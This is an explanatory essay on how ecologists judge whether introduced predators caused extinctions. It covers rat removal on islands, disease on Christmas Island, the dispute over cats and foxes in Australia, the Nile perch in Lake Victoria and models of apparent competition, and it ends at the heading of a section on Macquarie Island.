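Jones, Holmes, Butchart and colleagues (2016), in *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains*, found that removing invasive mammals benefited 596 populations of 236 native species on 181 islands. Some species returned to islands from which they had disappeared, and a later study of feral pigs, *Reduced vertebrate diversity independent of spatial scale following feral swine invasions*, cites 123 such returns from the 2016 review. Removals harmed seven native species. Four threatened species moved to a less severe Red List category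 as a direct result of removals, and none moved to a worse one.

These results come from a minority of the islands that conservationists have cleared of invasive species. *Decadal change in seabird-driven isotopes on islands with differing invasion histories* reports that there have been more than 1,500 successful eradications on over 960 islands, and that conservationists still rarely monitor native species afterwards. They may be more likely to monitor and write about the species they expect to recover. We therefore can't tell from the 596 populations what proportion of native species recover, though many do.

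Studies that follow several species are more informative, because they can also record the ones that do not respond. *Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population* reports one such study on Ilha do Meio, off Brazil. After researchers eradicated a very dense population of ship rats, masked boobies and an endemic lizard increased quickly. A small songbird, the Noronha elaenia, also increased, though its growth was less clearly linked to time since the eradication. The number of land crabs did not change. If better weather or more food had caused the recovery, the crabs might have increased too.

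A team also eradicated the rats on Big South Cape in 2006, and conservationists brought back 80 saddlebacks in 2011 and 2012. Land birds, reptiles, insects and other invertebrates have increased since, and so has plant cover. But the density of muttonbird burrows does not seem to have risen on islands cleared of rats, nor on nearby islands that never had any. Bell and colleagues therefore conclude that rats were probably only one of several reasons for the muttonbirds' decline.

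Removing a predator shows whether it was suppressing the species that survived it. Researchers have to infer the causes of extinctions by analogy, because extinct species cannot recover when the predator is gone. If saddlebacks disappear when rats arrive and do well again without them, rats are the most likely explanation for the loss of a wren that lived in the same forest and disappeared in the same years.

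### The native rats of Christmas Island

Rats can also kill native animals by bringing disease. Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, had two endemic rats, Maclear's rat and the bulldog rat. Both were abundant when naturalists first collected them in 1887. Ship rats probably arrived in 1899 on a steamer, the *Hindustan*, and both native species seem to have been extinct by 1908. Shortly before the extinctions, people saw sick Maclear's rats crawling along footpaths. Herbert Durham, a parasitologist visiting at the time, suspected a trypanosome, a single-celled blood parasite that fleas might have carried from the ship rats to the native ones.

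Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island (Indian Ocean)*, tested Durham's idea a century later on 21 museum specimens. They found trypanosome DNA in six. Four were ship rats, including three that earlier zoologists had identified as hybrids, and two were Maclear's rats. In almost every case the DNA matched *Trypanosoma lewisi*, a common parasite of rats. Three specimens from before 1899 had no trace of it.

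The samples are very small. The team could fully confirm the result for only one of the two infected Maclear's rats, an animal that Durham had reported as infected. All three specimens from before the ship rats came were bulldog rats, and all the later native ones were Maclear's rats, so the study cannot rule out that Maclear's rats already had the parasite. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, a review, describes the evidence as if scientists had samples of both species from both periods.

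Ship rats might also have eaten the native rats or competed with them for food. If competition was the cause, Christmas Island would be a rare case of a competitor driving a native species extinct. Wyatt and colleagues think both explanations are less likely than disease. They point out that ship rats and Pacific rats live together on eight of the Marshall Islands, and that the Christmas Island shrew, which rat trypanosomes would probably not infect, was still alive in 1985. The Marshall Islands comparison is weak because Pacific rats are successful invaders themselves and may cope with rivals better than rats that evolved alone on one island. The shrew is better evidence, though it ate different food from the rats and so may have competed with them less.

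The reports of sick animals and the speed of the collapse, which took nine years at most, both fit an epidemic. Another review, *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, treats this study as the only one so far to meet reasonable criteria for naming disease as the main cause of a mammal's extinction. Maclear's rat is extinct, so researchers cannot test how deadly the parasite was to it. However, most ship rats survive the infection, so they could have been a reservoir host and kept infecting the native rats until none were left.

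## Cats and foxes in mainland Australia

Australia has lost at least 40 mammal species, including Christmas Island's two native rats, since European colonisation began in 1788. No other country has lost nearly as many in that time. Australia's losses make up more than a third of the world's 113 modern mammal extinctions, according to *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* (Woinarski, Legge and colleagues, 2026). Most of the 40 species lived on the mainland, and many were once common over large areas. They included bandicoots, hopping mice, small wallabies and several bettongs, which are rabbit-sized relatives of kangaroos.

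Cats arrived with the colonists in 1788 and now live across the whole continent. Red foxes became established after releases in the 1870s and now occupy about 70 per cent of the continent, but not the tropical north or Tasmania. Woinarski and colleagues attribute most of the extinctions to these two predators. They do not attribute nine of the 40 extinctions to cats or foxes, including those of the thylacine, which hunting or disease eliminated, and the Bramble Cay melomys, a rodent that died out when the sea flooded its island.

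### The objection to expert opinion

In *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, Arian Wallach and Erick Lundgren argued that biologists had accepted this claim on little evidence. All seven reviews they found on the effects of cats and foxes on Australian mammals relied on expert opinion. Some turned these opinions into scores, which look like measurements but are no more reliable than the opinions themselves. The seven include the global reviews by Szabo, Medina, Doherty and their colleagues, so the objection also applies to the worldwide counts of extinctions caused by predators.

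Expert judgement may still be correct, so Wallach and Lundgren checked it against the original records and field studies.

A predator can only have caused a loss if it arrived before the native species disappeared. Wallach and Lundgren compared the last confirmed records of 164 lost populations, from 52 species, with maps of when cats and foxes reached each area. They could not confirm that foxes arrived before the loss for 43.6 per cent of the populations whose loss had been attributed to foxes. For cats, the figure was 19.6 per cent.

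These percentages combine records that contradict the expected order with records too vague to test it. For foxes, 35.4 per cent of the populations were last recorded before the earliest estimate of their arrival, and another 8.2 per cent were uncertain. For cats, only 1.2 per cent were last recorded before they arrived, and 18.4 per cent were uncertain. The timing therefore seriously weakens the case against foxes, but only slightly weakens the one against cats.

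The Red List says cats and foxes wiped out the southern pig-footed bandicoot. On Wallach and Lundgren's website, *Southern pig-footed bandicoot* gives last records from five regions, all dating from 5 to 95 years before foxes arrived. The corresponding page on cats puts the last record at or after the cat's arrival in three of those regions and leaves the order uncertain in the other two.

Wallach and Lundgren collected 331 studies of threatened mammals and foxes or cats. For 76 per cent of the species said to be threatened by foxes, and 80 per cent of those said to be threatened by cats, they found no supporting study with data on both predator and prey populations. About half of the studies that reported both kinds of data failed to support the hypothesis that the predators threaten the prey. Many species had only weaker support. Remains in fox droppings show that foxes eat or scavenge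 an animal, but not that they reduce its numbers. The Australian government nevertheless rates both predators as a very high threat to the mountain pygmy possum based on such remains. Studies of poison baiting often count the native mammals but not the foxes, so they cannot show that the baiting worked.

Finally, they pooled 45 sets of data on 14 threatened species to see whether native mammals were scarcer where, or when, predators were more abundant. They used Fisher's z, a rescaled correlation in which zero means no relationship and a negative value means that one population is low when the other is high. For foxes, comparisons between places gave −0.43 (an ordinary correlation of about −0.41), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.73 to −0.13. Comparisons over time gave −0.16, with an interval consistent with either a strong effect or none. For cats the figure was +0.25, not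 statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the data came from larger species, so the analysis could have missed an effect of cats on small prey.

Wallach and Lundgren also doubt the usual account of how cats and foxes could have caused the extinctions. Small mammals in Australia react to fox scent much like those in Israel and the United States, which evolved with foxes. This casts doubt on biologists' long-held assumption that Australian mammals did not recognise cats and foxes as dangerous. Predators with a varied diet also usually switch to more common prey when one species becomes rare, which should spare the last survivors.

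In an article for general readers, Wallach and Lundgren wrote that nobody knows whether cats and foxes caused the extinctions. Despite their doubts, they pointed to strong evidence that the predators were responsible. Most of the extinct species weighed between 35 grams and 5.5 kilograms, a convenient size for a cat or a fox to hunt, and they know of no other explanation for that pattern.

### The reply on dates and numbers

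Woinarski and colleagues reject almost all of this. Several of them, including Woinarski and Doherty, wrote reviews that Wallach and Lundgren had criticised. The group links the criticism to "compassionate conservation", a movement that opposes killing animals to protect other species. Neither side is neutral, but both worked partly from the same data, so readers can see where they differ.

Their main objection to the timing is that a last record is a poor guide to when a species died out. Many of these mammals lived in deserts that collectors seldom visited, so a species could have survived for decades after the last specimen reached a museum. Aboriginal people who lived there often described animals surviving much longer, yet only 9 of the 178 last dates in Wallach and Lundgren's database came from such accounts. Another 53 were for one species, the greater bilby, a burrowing marsupial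 that can live alongside cats when they are scarce.

Woinarski and colleagues reanalysed the dates with a statistical model that allowed for uncertain records and kept the bilby from dominating the result. On average, the last sighting of a species came 41 years after cats arrived and 4 years after foxes did. They also report that every valid record of a loss falls after cats arrived, using the earliest date in each range of estimates for the cat's arrival. Wallach and Lundgren had instead counted every ambiguous case as unconfirmed. The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest, since Woinarski and colleagues found only two losses dated before cats arrived, and both were undated bones to which Wallach and Lundgren had assigned the years 1788 and 1789.

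The result for foxes is less decisive. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 years before foxes arrived to 11 years after, so the model does not establish that losses generally followed their arrival. Woinarski and colleagues suggest that cats had already eliminated some species, or that foxes killed off species so quickly that the last sightings fall close to when foxes arrived.

Eyewitness accounts support a rapid collapse in some districts. Charles Hoy, a museum collector, wrote in 1919 that wallabies had overrun the country around Tamworth, New South Wales, three years earlier but disappeared soon after foxes came. Woinarski and colleagues also cite a study which found that, in each district of the state, bettongs died out within five years of the fox's arrival.

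Even complete and accurate dates would prove only that cats or foxes could have caused the losses. Sheep, rabbits and changes in burning also followed colonisation, and a gap of 41 years is long enough for them to have caused the losses instead.

Woinarski and colleagues explain why predator and prey numbers may not move in opposite directions. In dry parts of Australia, rain produces more food, so native mammals, cats and foxes increase together. Fertile places may also support more of all three. Cats may be scarce in an area because they have already eaten most of the prey. The most vulnerable mammals have gone, so researchers are left studying the species that cope best.

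Killing foxes can also let cats increase. The University of Melbourne's *Victoria's feral cats move in for the kill* reports that cat densities were often higher where managers had baited foxes, by up to 3.7 times. If a native mammal does not recover after fox baiting, cats may have replaced foxes as its predator. These arguments explain how cats could be harmful without a negative correlation, but they do not show that cats are harmful.

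### Islands without predators

The better evidence comes from islands that cats and foxes never reached. Woinarski and colleagues list four pairs of closely related species that disappeared from all of their mainland range. In each pair, one species also lived on such islands, and only that one survives.

| Survived on islands | Had no island population and died out |
|---|---|
| Greater stick-nest rat | Lesser stick-nest rat |
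| Burrowing bettong | Desert bettong |
| Shark Bay bandicoot | Desert bandicoot |
| Rufous hare-wallaby | Central hare-wallaby |

The survivors were probably not much hardier than their extinct relatives, because close relatives tend to have similar bodies and habits, and the survivors also disappeared from the mainland. Whatever eliminated them there must have been absent or much weaker on the islands. Cats and foxes fit this description, and they had spread throughout the mainland ranges of all eight species, while other threats varied greatly from one area to another.

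Wallach and Lundgren point out that the islands differed from the mainland in other ways. An epidemic that never reached the islands would have produced the same pattern. The four pairs are also not fully independent, because three of the survivors lived on the same two islands, Bernier and Dorre, off Western Australia. The pairs considerably narrow the possible causes, but cats and foxes are not the only ones left.

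In at least one case, people also brought the predator to the island. A small bettong was abundant on St Francis Island and hopped into the homestead to eat table scraps. According to an early naturalist quoted by Woinarski and colleagues, people released cats to get rid of the bettongs, and the cats eliminated them.

### Releases inside and outside fences

Fenced reserves allow the same kind of test on the mainland as rat removal does on islands. Conservationists choose a site where a native mammal used to live, build a fence that cats and foxes cannot cross, and remove any cats and foxes inside. They then release members of the native species from a surviving population.

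Woinarski and colleagues report that these releases mostly succeed where cats and foxes are absent or heavily controlled, and almost always fail elsewhere. In some projects, conservationists released the same species in comparable habitat on both sides of the fence. The animals flourished inside but failed to establish outside, where predators killed many of them. Wallach and Lundgren had found no study that compared sites with and without the predator both before and after its removal. Woinarski and colleagues argue that some of these projects come close to that design, because the mammals had disappeared when predators were present, lived there again once the fence kept predators out, and failed to establish where predators remained.

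The burrowing bettong once lived across more than a million square kilometres of the mainland. Reintroductions there have succeeded only in fenced areas where managers had removed the foxes and either removed the cats or greatly reduced their numbers. Foxes have sometimes broken in and killed between 36 and 77 per cent of the bettongs, even when rabbits were 700 times as abundant as bettongs. Because the foxes had so much other food, these killings are strong evidence against the argument that predators leave rare prey alone.

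But fences can exclude more than cats and foxes. *Threat: Invasive alien and other problematic species*, a summary of conservation studies, describes an Australian fence that also kept out rabbits. *Bilby*, another page on Wallach and Lundgren's website, reports that the reserves in which bilbies survived better also excluded dingoes. Where a fence excludes rabbits, their absence might be part of the reason native mammals do well, but it is a poor explanation for the bettongs, which were living among very large numbers of rabbits when the foxes got in.

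Wallach and Lundgren object that released animals do not behave like an established population, and that native predators also cause reintroductions to fail. They consider such failures irrelevant to why species went extinct. That conclusion seems too strong, because reintroductions have repeatedly failed where predators were present and succeeded where they were absent, which shows that cats and foxes can now keep these species out of their old range.

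Wallach and Lundgren give more weight to a study of plains rats, native rodents that could pass freely through a reserve's fence. Researchers regularly recorded the rats inside the reserve, but the animals abruptly became rare at the fence line. Wallach and Lundgren accept that the cats and foxes outside caused this difference, though they note that the study used a single line of survey sites and that fencing out native predators has produced similar results.

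The eastern barred bandicoot helps to distinguish the effects of cats from those of foxes. As evidence against cats as a cause of extinction, Wallach and Lundgren mention that it lived with them on the mainland for more than 150 years and still does in Tasmania. But Tasmania has no foxes. Woinarski and colleagues report that the species has also established on Victorian islands that have a few cats but no foxes. Both findings would make sense if this bandicoot can tolerate cats at low density but not foxes.

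### Population changes since 2000

Woinarski and colleagues write that threatened mammals increased by an average of 680 per cent between 2000 and 2017 where managers controlled predators effectively, while populations exposed to predators declined by 80 per cent. Both figures come from *Effects of different management strategies on long-term trends* (Tulloch, Jackson and colleagues, 2023), which combined 1,808 series of population counts for 71 threatened or near-threatened species and subspecies. Its results by type of management are more complicated.

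| Management | Species and subspecies | Average change, 2000–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Islands and fenced areas without cats or foxes | 17 | +680% |
| Sustained baiting of predators elsewhere | 9 | −53% |
| No known management | 42 | −63% |
| Other management, such as fire or weed control | 20 | −80% |

The 80 per cent decline therefore applies only to sites where managers worked mainly on other threats. Unmanaged populations, which were also exposed to predators, fell by 63 per cent. The 680 per cent increase is imprecise, with bounds from 179 to 2,905 per cent. Three species account for much of it, and some of these populations began with a few released animals and had room to multiply. Reintroduced populations grew by 56 per cent a year, about twice as fast as those that had always lived in a haven.

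Most rows of the table also describe different species, so they differ in more than the type of site. Comparisons within the same species are better, but few exist. Tulloch and colleagues had data from both inside and outside havens for only four species. These species increased inside havens and fell by 26 per cent outside, despite baiting. Five species had both baited and unbaited populations. By 2017, the baited populations were at 74 per cent of their starting level and the unbaited ones at 10 per cent. These comparisons are small, but they favour the view that predators are keeping the surviving populations low.

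### Other causes, and the state of the dispute

Woinarski and colleagues accept that other changes contributed to some of the extinctions. Colonists interrupted Aboriginal burning, cleared land, persecuted dingoes and brought in livestock and rabbits, which stripped the ground of plants. Fire and grazing could starve native mammals, or expose them to cats and foxes by removing cover. *Correlates of Recent Declines of Rodents in Northern and Southern Australia* concludes that habitat structure is important in the declines of both rodents and marsupials, and recommends limiting large fires and heavy grazing while continuing to control predators. Competition with grazing animals for food may also have contributed to losses that biologists now attribute to predators.

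Disease is another possible cause. Wallach and Lundgren cite a hypothesis that an epidemic spread through the mammals of Western Australia between 1875 and 1925. This could explain why some populations disappeared before foxes arrived and why others survived on islands, but not why predators kill so many of the animals that conservationists release today.

The Biodiversity Council, an Australian expert group that includes several of the reply's authors, called Wallach and Lundgren's case "denialist" in a press release, *Cats and foxes did it* (2026). It also said that they did not consider species that survived only on islands. Wallach and Lundgren's paper does discuss islands, as well as fences, and finds that evidence compelling but limited. It discusses Aboriginal testimony much less.

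Wallach and Lundgren do not appear to have answered the reanalysis in a scientific journal. *Reigning cats and foxes* (2026), a magazine article under their names, came out two months after the reply, but its abstract summarises the Biodiversity Council's case and contains no defence of theirs. Their criticism still holds for many individual species, whose Red List entries name a cause that nobody has tested. It is less convincing for the extinctions as a group, because the sizes of the lost species, the survivors on islands and the results of the fenced releases all point to cats and foxes. None of this evidence depends on the last-record dates.

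## Nile perch in Lake Victoria

Lake Victoria lost perhaps 200 species of fish, most of them in the 1980s, just as an introduced predator, the Nile perch (*Lates niloticus*), became abundant. The timing is clearer here than in Australia, because trawlers weighed both predator and prey before, during and after the collapse. It is difficult to isolate the perch's effect, however, because people were also overfishing parts of the lake, and nutrients from farms and towns were feeding algal blooms.

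### The lake before the boom

More than 500 species of haplochromine cichlid, mostly small fish that carry their young in their mouths, lived only in Lake Victoria. *The Fish Fauna of Lake Victoria*, by Witte, Kishe-Machumu and colleagues, describes 15 feeding groups, including species that scraped algae off rocks, crushed snails, or ate the eggs and young of other cichlids. The lake was dry between 18,000 and 15,000 years ago, so many of these species may have evolved since then, though their ancestry is older. In the late 1960s haplochromines made up more than 80 per cent of the catch of bottom-living fish.

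Most fishermen wanted larger fish, especially two native tilapias. In 1905, when gill nets from Europe arrived, a 50-metre net caught 50 to 100 tilapias a night. By 1970, a net of the same length caught less than one tilapia every two nights. To make up for shrinking catches, people released Nile perch and four foreign species of tilapia in the 1950s.

According to *Causes and effects of the Lake Victoria ecological revolution* (Goudswaard 2006), someone made the first, unofficial release of perch at Jinja, Uganda, in August 1954, using fish from Lake Albert. Biologists were still debating whether to introduce the species when a fisherman caught one in May 1960. Officials then released 35 half-grown perch and 339 fingerlings at Entebbe in 1962 and 1963, and eight more perch went into Kenya's Nyanza Gulf. Perch still seemed scarce in 1969–70, when a trawl survey caught about a kilogram per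 hour in Kenya, half a kilogram in Uganda and almost none in Tanzania.

### The boom and the collapse

The perch became abundant first in Kenya, then in Uganda, and last in Tanzania at the southern end of the lake. Goudswaard compiled catch rates from several trawlers. The table gives them in kilograms per hour, with haplochromines first and perch second.

| Year | Nyanza Gulf, Kenya | Ugandan waters | Mwanza Gulf, Tanzania |
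|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 440 / 1 | 327 / trace | 548 / 0 |
| 1974 | 149 / 6 | no data | 1,376 / 0 |
| 1979 | 59 / 46 | no data | 1,182 / 1 |
| 1981 | 0 / 169 | 392 / 4 | 789 / 4 |
| 1983 | no data | 265 / 54 | 629 / 19 |
| 1985 | no data | 18 / 235 | 326 / 103 |
| 1986 | 9 / 273 | 0 / 80 | 93 / 174 |
| 1987 | no data | no data | 4 / 203 |

The surveys used different boats and nets, so small differences in catch mean little. But in all three areas, haplochromines almost disappeared from the trawls within about four years of the perch becoming common. Nutrient pollution had been building up for decades. To explain these declines, it would have had to reach a critical level in each area just as the perch arrived.

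Witte and colleagues report that cichlids on rocky shores and along the papyrus fringes, where perch are scarce, suffered less than those in open water. Several small nearby lakes that the perch never reached still have species identical or similar to those lost from the main lake. Those lakes also escaped the nutrient pollution, however, so comparing them with the main lake cannot separate the effects of the perch from those of the pollution.

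### How many species died out

*Testing alternative hypotheses for the decline of cichlid fish in Lake Victoria* (Ngoepe, Merz and colleagues, 2024) puts the loss at about 200 species, or 40 per cent of the lake's endemic cichlids, and calls it the largest mass extinction scientists have witnessed. By comparison, Saban and Wiens's worldwide analysis covered 912 extinctions.

The figure of 200 species comes from a 1992 estimate, and Witte and colleagues say only that this many "may have gone extinct". The early surveys weighed all haplochromines together rather than by species. Researchers have monitored individual species by consistent methods since before the Nile perch boom in only one part of the lake, along a line of stations across the Mwanza Gulf.

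Many of the species had no scientific name when they disappeared. *Two new species of zooplanktivorous haplochromine cichlids from Lake Victoria, Tanzania* (2013) formally described two species. One had been common in the Mwanza Gulf until 1985, and biologists had studied it under a nickname since the late 1970s. The other was known only from catches in a single gulf in 1985 and 1986. Some zoologists have doubted that such similar fish were separate species. Witte and colleagues answer that in many cases researchers found no sign of interbreeding between presumed species that lived side by side.

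Some species thought to be extinct may also survive. The conservation organisation Shoal reports that recent sampling found *Lipochromis microdon*, a cichlid that eats the larvae of other cichlids and had seemed extinct since the 1980s. The loss would still be very large after a few rediscoveries like this, but nobody knows the total to within a few dozen species.

### Why the perch stayed rare for 25 years

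If Nile perch could eat so many of the lake's fish in the 1980s, it is odd that they had so little effect in the 1960s, when food was abundant. Goudswaard suggests that cichlids were keeping perch numbers low. Adult perch eat cichlids, but cichlids probably ate perch eggs and larvae, and competed with young perch for plankton and insect larvae. On this view, perch could breed well only where something else had already reduced the number of cichlids.

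The Nyanza Gulf fits the idea that young perch survive better where cichlids are scarce. Fishermen had overfished its cichlids by the early 1970s, and the catch rate fell by about two-thirds between 1969 and 1974, when perch were still scarce. The perch boom began there, and the first large catches included young perch. In the Mwanza Gulf, by contrast, the first perch to arrive in numbers were half-grown or adult, and trawlers found none under ten centimetres until 1985. Goudswaard infers that perch from Kenya spread in a wave and ate most of the cichlids in each new area, which made it safe for their young.

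In this account, overfishing was the trigger in one gulf, and perch caused most of the later decline elsewhere. The account does not require cichlids to have declined everywhere before the perch came, and in Ugandan waters their catch rate was slightly higher in 1981, just before the perch boom there, than in 1969. No one has confirmed the central assumption that cichlids ate young perch, and Goudswaard had no evidence for it from stomach contents.

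The boom may not have needed a trigger at all. Downing, Galic and colleagues (2013), in *Was Lates Late?*, asked when it should have come if the perch had simply multiplied from a few founders. They used the logistic equation, the standard model of a population that grows freely at first and then levels off:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the total weight of perch in the lake, r is the growth rate and K is the most the lake can support. The model starts with four perch, each 20 centimetres long, in 1954. It uses an r of 0.73 per year, at which a small population nearly doubles every eleven months, and a K of 963,200 tonnes. The boom is taken to start when the stock passes 5 per cent of K, which happens in the model in 1979, the same year the boom began in Kenya. The whole lake would have held only about 20 tonnes of perch in 1969, so surveys would have found few even though the population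 was growing as fast as it could.

In the model, the boom starts in 1985 if cichlids cut the perch's growth rate by 20 per cent until then, and in 2004 if they halved it. This counts against strong suppression by cichlids, but the model might not reveal a mild effect. Downing and colleagues consider 0.8 a high but possible growth rate, and reducing it by 10 per cent, to 0.72, gives almost the same start date. The model also doesn't explain why the boom started in Kenya when most of the perch had been released in Ugandan waters. Downing and colleagues, who include Goudswaard and Witte, accept that cichlids might have held perch back locally.

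### Fishing, algae and murky water

Fishing clearly reduced the cichlids in some places. After the 1969 survey estimated the lake's haplochromine stock at 600,000 tonnes, a factory in Mwanza began turning 10 to 15 tonnes of these fish a day into animal feed. That was less than 1 per cent of the stock per year, but the trawlers took it from a small area. In the Mwanza Gulf, the largest haplochromines, mainly fish-eaters, had disappeared from catches by 1980, when perch were still rare there.

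Fishing is a poor explanation for the final collapse of the cichlids. Goudswaard points out that their decline in the Mwanza Gulf continued after the trawl fishery stopped in 1986. Cichlids also vanished from areas where few people fished for them. In the Kagera area, on the lake's western side, the cichlid catch rate fell from 490 kilograms an hour in 1977 to 38 in 1985 and zero in 1986, while the perch catch rate rose from zero to 259.

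Nutrient pollution is harder to rule out. When phosphorus and nitrogen wash into a lake, algae multiply and cloud the water, and their decay uses up oxygen in deep water. King, Wienhues and colleagues (2024), in *Anthropogenic Eutrophication Drives Major Food Web Changes in Mwanza Gulf, Lake Victoria*, measured plant pigments in mud from the bottom of the gulf. The pigments began to increase around 1920 and peaked around 1985, in the middle of the perch boom. King and colleagues attribute the increase to nutrients rather than to changes in the food web. Witte and colleagues agree that losing the algae-eating cichlids could not have caused the blooms, because fish had eaten less than 5 per cent of the algae's gross daily production.

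Low oxygen could have killed cichlids directly, and upwellings of oxygen-poor water did cause mass fish deaths. But haplochromines tolerate low oxygen fairly well, and Witte and colleagues think others have overstated this threat. Some of the surviving fish have since adapted to low oxygen. In one plankton-eating species, gill surface area is now 64 per cent larger than in specimens from the 1970s. Its head has also become smaller, which should help it swim faster and escape predators. Both low oxygen and perch may therefore have driven changes in the surviving fish.

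Murky water can eliminate cichlid species by leading them to interbreed. Many closely related cichlids recognise mates by the males' bright colours, and when females cannot see those colours, two species may merge into one. Witte and colleagues report that clearer parts of the lake have more cichlid species living together, and that hybridisation has probably affected several species, including some on the rocky shores where perch are scarce. Interbreeding could account for some of the missing species, but not for the disappearance of more than a thousand kilograms of fish from an hour's trawl, because hybrids would still add to the catch.

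Competition from introduced fish also did some harm. The Fish Site reports experiments in which perch swallowed a fish in minutes, while cichlids of the same size needed many hours because a second set of jaws narrows their throats. Fish-eating cichlids therefore faced a competitor that ate faster and could also eat them. In a clearer case, Witte and colleagues attribute the final disappearance of the native tilapias mainly to competition from the introduced Nile tilapia, which had largely replaced them before perch came to dominate the lake. However, people had already overfished the native tilapias.

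### Two centuries of fish teeth

The most serious recent challenge to the predation account comes from fossils. Ngoepe and colleagues collected 635 fish teeth from two mud cores from the Mwanza Gulf, covering about 200 years. In the core nearer the shore, haplochromine teeth became more common until about 1954 and then declined. In the core farther from shore, they had been declining since the early nineteenth century. Perch first appeared in the gulf in 1961 and stayed rare until the 1980s, so they cannot have started either decline. Ngoepe and colleagues conclude that nutrient pollution probably started the decline of the smaller cichlids, that fishing may have started the decline of the larger ones, and that perch may then have sped up the collapse.

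The dates fit pollution less well than this suggests. Near the shore, cichlids kept increasing for about thirty years after algae began to multiply. Farther out, their decline seems to have begun about a century before the algae increased. That early date is doubtful, because King and colleagues dated a core from the same spot and found that ages before about 1900 were very uncertain.

The teeth also measure how common haplochromines were as a group, not how many species there were, and all of them come from one gulf. Despite any decline after 1954, trawlers there were still catching more than a tonne of haplochromines an hour in the 1970s. The cores show that cichlids were already under pressure before the perch boom, but not that 200 species would have died out without it.

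Genetic evidence points to a later crash. *Severe Bottleneck Impacted the Genomic Structure of Egg-Eating Cichlids in Lake Victoria* (2024) reports genomic signs that populations of four surviving species shrank sharply from the 1970s or 1980s and grew again in the 1990s and 2000s. This timing matches the rise of the Nile perch and the later fishing of them, although a decline starting in the 1970s would also overlap with the trawl fishery.

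### The partial recovery

In the 1990s, factories around the lake began exporting perch fillets to Europe and Asia. Heavy fishing reduced the perch population, and some cichlids came back. *Biodiversity and Fishery Sustainability in the Lake Victoria Basin* describes the return of native species that biologists had thought extinct, and suggests that heavy perch fishing may help other species. By 2000, fishermen in Tanzania were landing 17,000 tonnes of haplochromine cichlids a year, up from almost none at the end of the 1980s.

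The cichlids' recovery resembles what happened on islands after people removed rats, though nobody planned it as an experiment. It is good evidence that Nile perch predation had reduced cichlid numbers, because the water had not obviously improved. In King's cores from the Mwanza Gulf, algal pigments levelled off after 1985 without returning to their old level, yet cichlids increased there in the following decade. If algae alone had been suppressing the cichlids, they should have stayed rare.

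Later increases in cichlids are harder to interpret, because both a fall in Nile perch and better conditions in the lake could have helped them. *The Nile perch fishery of Lake Victoria* (Mkumbo and Marshall, 2015) reports that the weight of perch in the lake fell by half in 2007 and that their prey increased. It also reports evidence that conditions in the lake had improved and that prey sensitive to low oxygen had become more common.

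Most of the lost species have not returned. The recovery mainly involved cichlids that eat plankton or debris on the lake bed, and only about 30 per cent of the species in each group came back. Researchers sampled the Mwanza Gulf often between 1987 and 2011 without catching many of the specialists, such as those that ate scales, parasites or prawns.

### What the perch ate when the cichlids ran out

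Like rats and cats on islands, the perch had other food. Witte and colleagues report that after the collapse, perch longer than 20 centimetres ate mainly a small native shrimp (*Caridina nilotica*), a sardine-sized native fish called dagaa (*Rastrineobola argentea*), and young perch.

The loss of the cichlids probably made shrimps and dagaa more plentiful, because cichlids had eaten young shrimps and competed with dagaa for plankton. After the cichlids collapsed, shrimps increased greatly and the total weight of dagaa in the lake roughly quadrupled. Dagaa were also safer from perch than the cichlids had been, since perch ate them mainly in water less than 12 metres deep.

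Cannibalism helped adult Nile perch live on food too small for them to hunt efficiently. Young perch ate plankton, insect larvae and shrimps, and large perch ate the young. This was not strictly hyperpredation, because shrimps and dagaa are native, but it put the last cichlids in similar danger.

The perch's new diet was poorer. Nkalubo (2014) reports that the perch's condition factor, which measures how heavy a fish is for its length, fell from its 1960s value of 1.4 after the cichlids became scarce. When some cichlids recovered, the perch went back to eating them.

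## Introduced prey that keep predators numerous

A predator that depends on one prey species rarely eats it to extinction, because the predator usually goes hungry and declines as the prey becomes scarce. Predators with other food do not face this limit. Nile perch lived on shrimps and dagaa after most of the cichlids had gone. Similarly, a disease can persist in a reservoir host after killing most of its other hosts.

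Alfred Lotka, a founder of mathematical ecology, described the problem in the 1920s using fishing as an example. If a rare fish lived alone, boats would stop fishing for it once the catch no longer paid for the trip. But boats that go out for a common fish keep catching the rare one in the same nets, and may wipe it out. Holt and Bonsall (2017), in *Apparent Competition*, quote his remark as an early statement of the idea.

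In *Predation, Apparent Competition, and the Structure of Prey Communities*, Holt (1977) turned the idea that prey species can harm each other by feeding a shared predator into a general theory and coined the term "apparent competition". He showed that if the predator's numbers depend on its food, each of two prey species should be scarcer than if it were the predator's only prey. Around 2000, Franck Courchamp and colleagues modelled the extreme case, hyperpredation, for islands where introduced rabbits sustain the cats that eat native birds.

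### A model with birds, cats and rabbits

In Holt's model, predators increase when their prey supply more energy than they need, and decline when the prey supply less. Suppose that cats on an island eat only birds. Let *a* be the rate at which one cat kills birds, as a share of all the birds, *b* the energy in one bird, and *C* the energy a cat needs to survive and replace itself. The cats stop increasing once the number of birds falls to *C*/(*ab*), which is above zero, so some birds remain. If people then introduce rabbits, the cats can get all the energy they need from rabbits and stay numerous even when the birds are gone.

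The birds' fate depends on how many cats there are. Their number changes each year by

rB(1 − B/K) − aPB

Here B is the number of birds, P is the number of cats, K is the number of birds the island can support, and r is the birds' growth rate when they are few and there are no cats. The first part is the logistic growth used earlier for the Nile perch. The second part is the number of birds the cats kill.

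Suppose r is 0.3 and a is 0.01, so each cat kills about 1 per cent of the birds a year. The bird population holds steady when B = K(1 − aP/r). With 20 cats, aP is 0.2 and the birds settle at a third of K. If the cats then increase to 50 because they can also eat rabbits, aP rises to 0.5, which is greater than r, so the birds die faster than they can breed, however few are left. On an island that could support 1,000 birds, the population would fall from 333 to one in about 27 years.

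These birds can tolerate at most r/a cats, or 30. Rabbits breed much faster. With an r of 2, they could tolerate 100 cats even if cats caught them twice as easily as birds, and with 50 cats they would settle at half their own K. This is why native prey may go extinct if they breed more slowly than the new prey or are easier to catch, as Serrouya (2015) notes.

Holt and Bonsall describe a laboratory test with two species of moth and a wasp whose young feed on the caterpillars of both. Each moth species persisted when caged alone with the wasp. When the experimenters connected the cages so that the wasps could move between them, one species, the Mediterranean flour moth, quickly died out. This happened in every repeat, although the set-up prevented the moths from competing directly. The theory predicts that the surviving moth should support more wasps on average than the other, but it did not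 seem to.

### Parakeets on Macquarie Island

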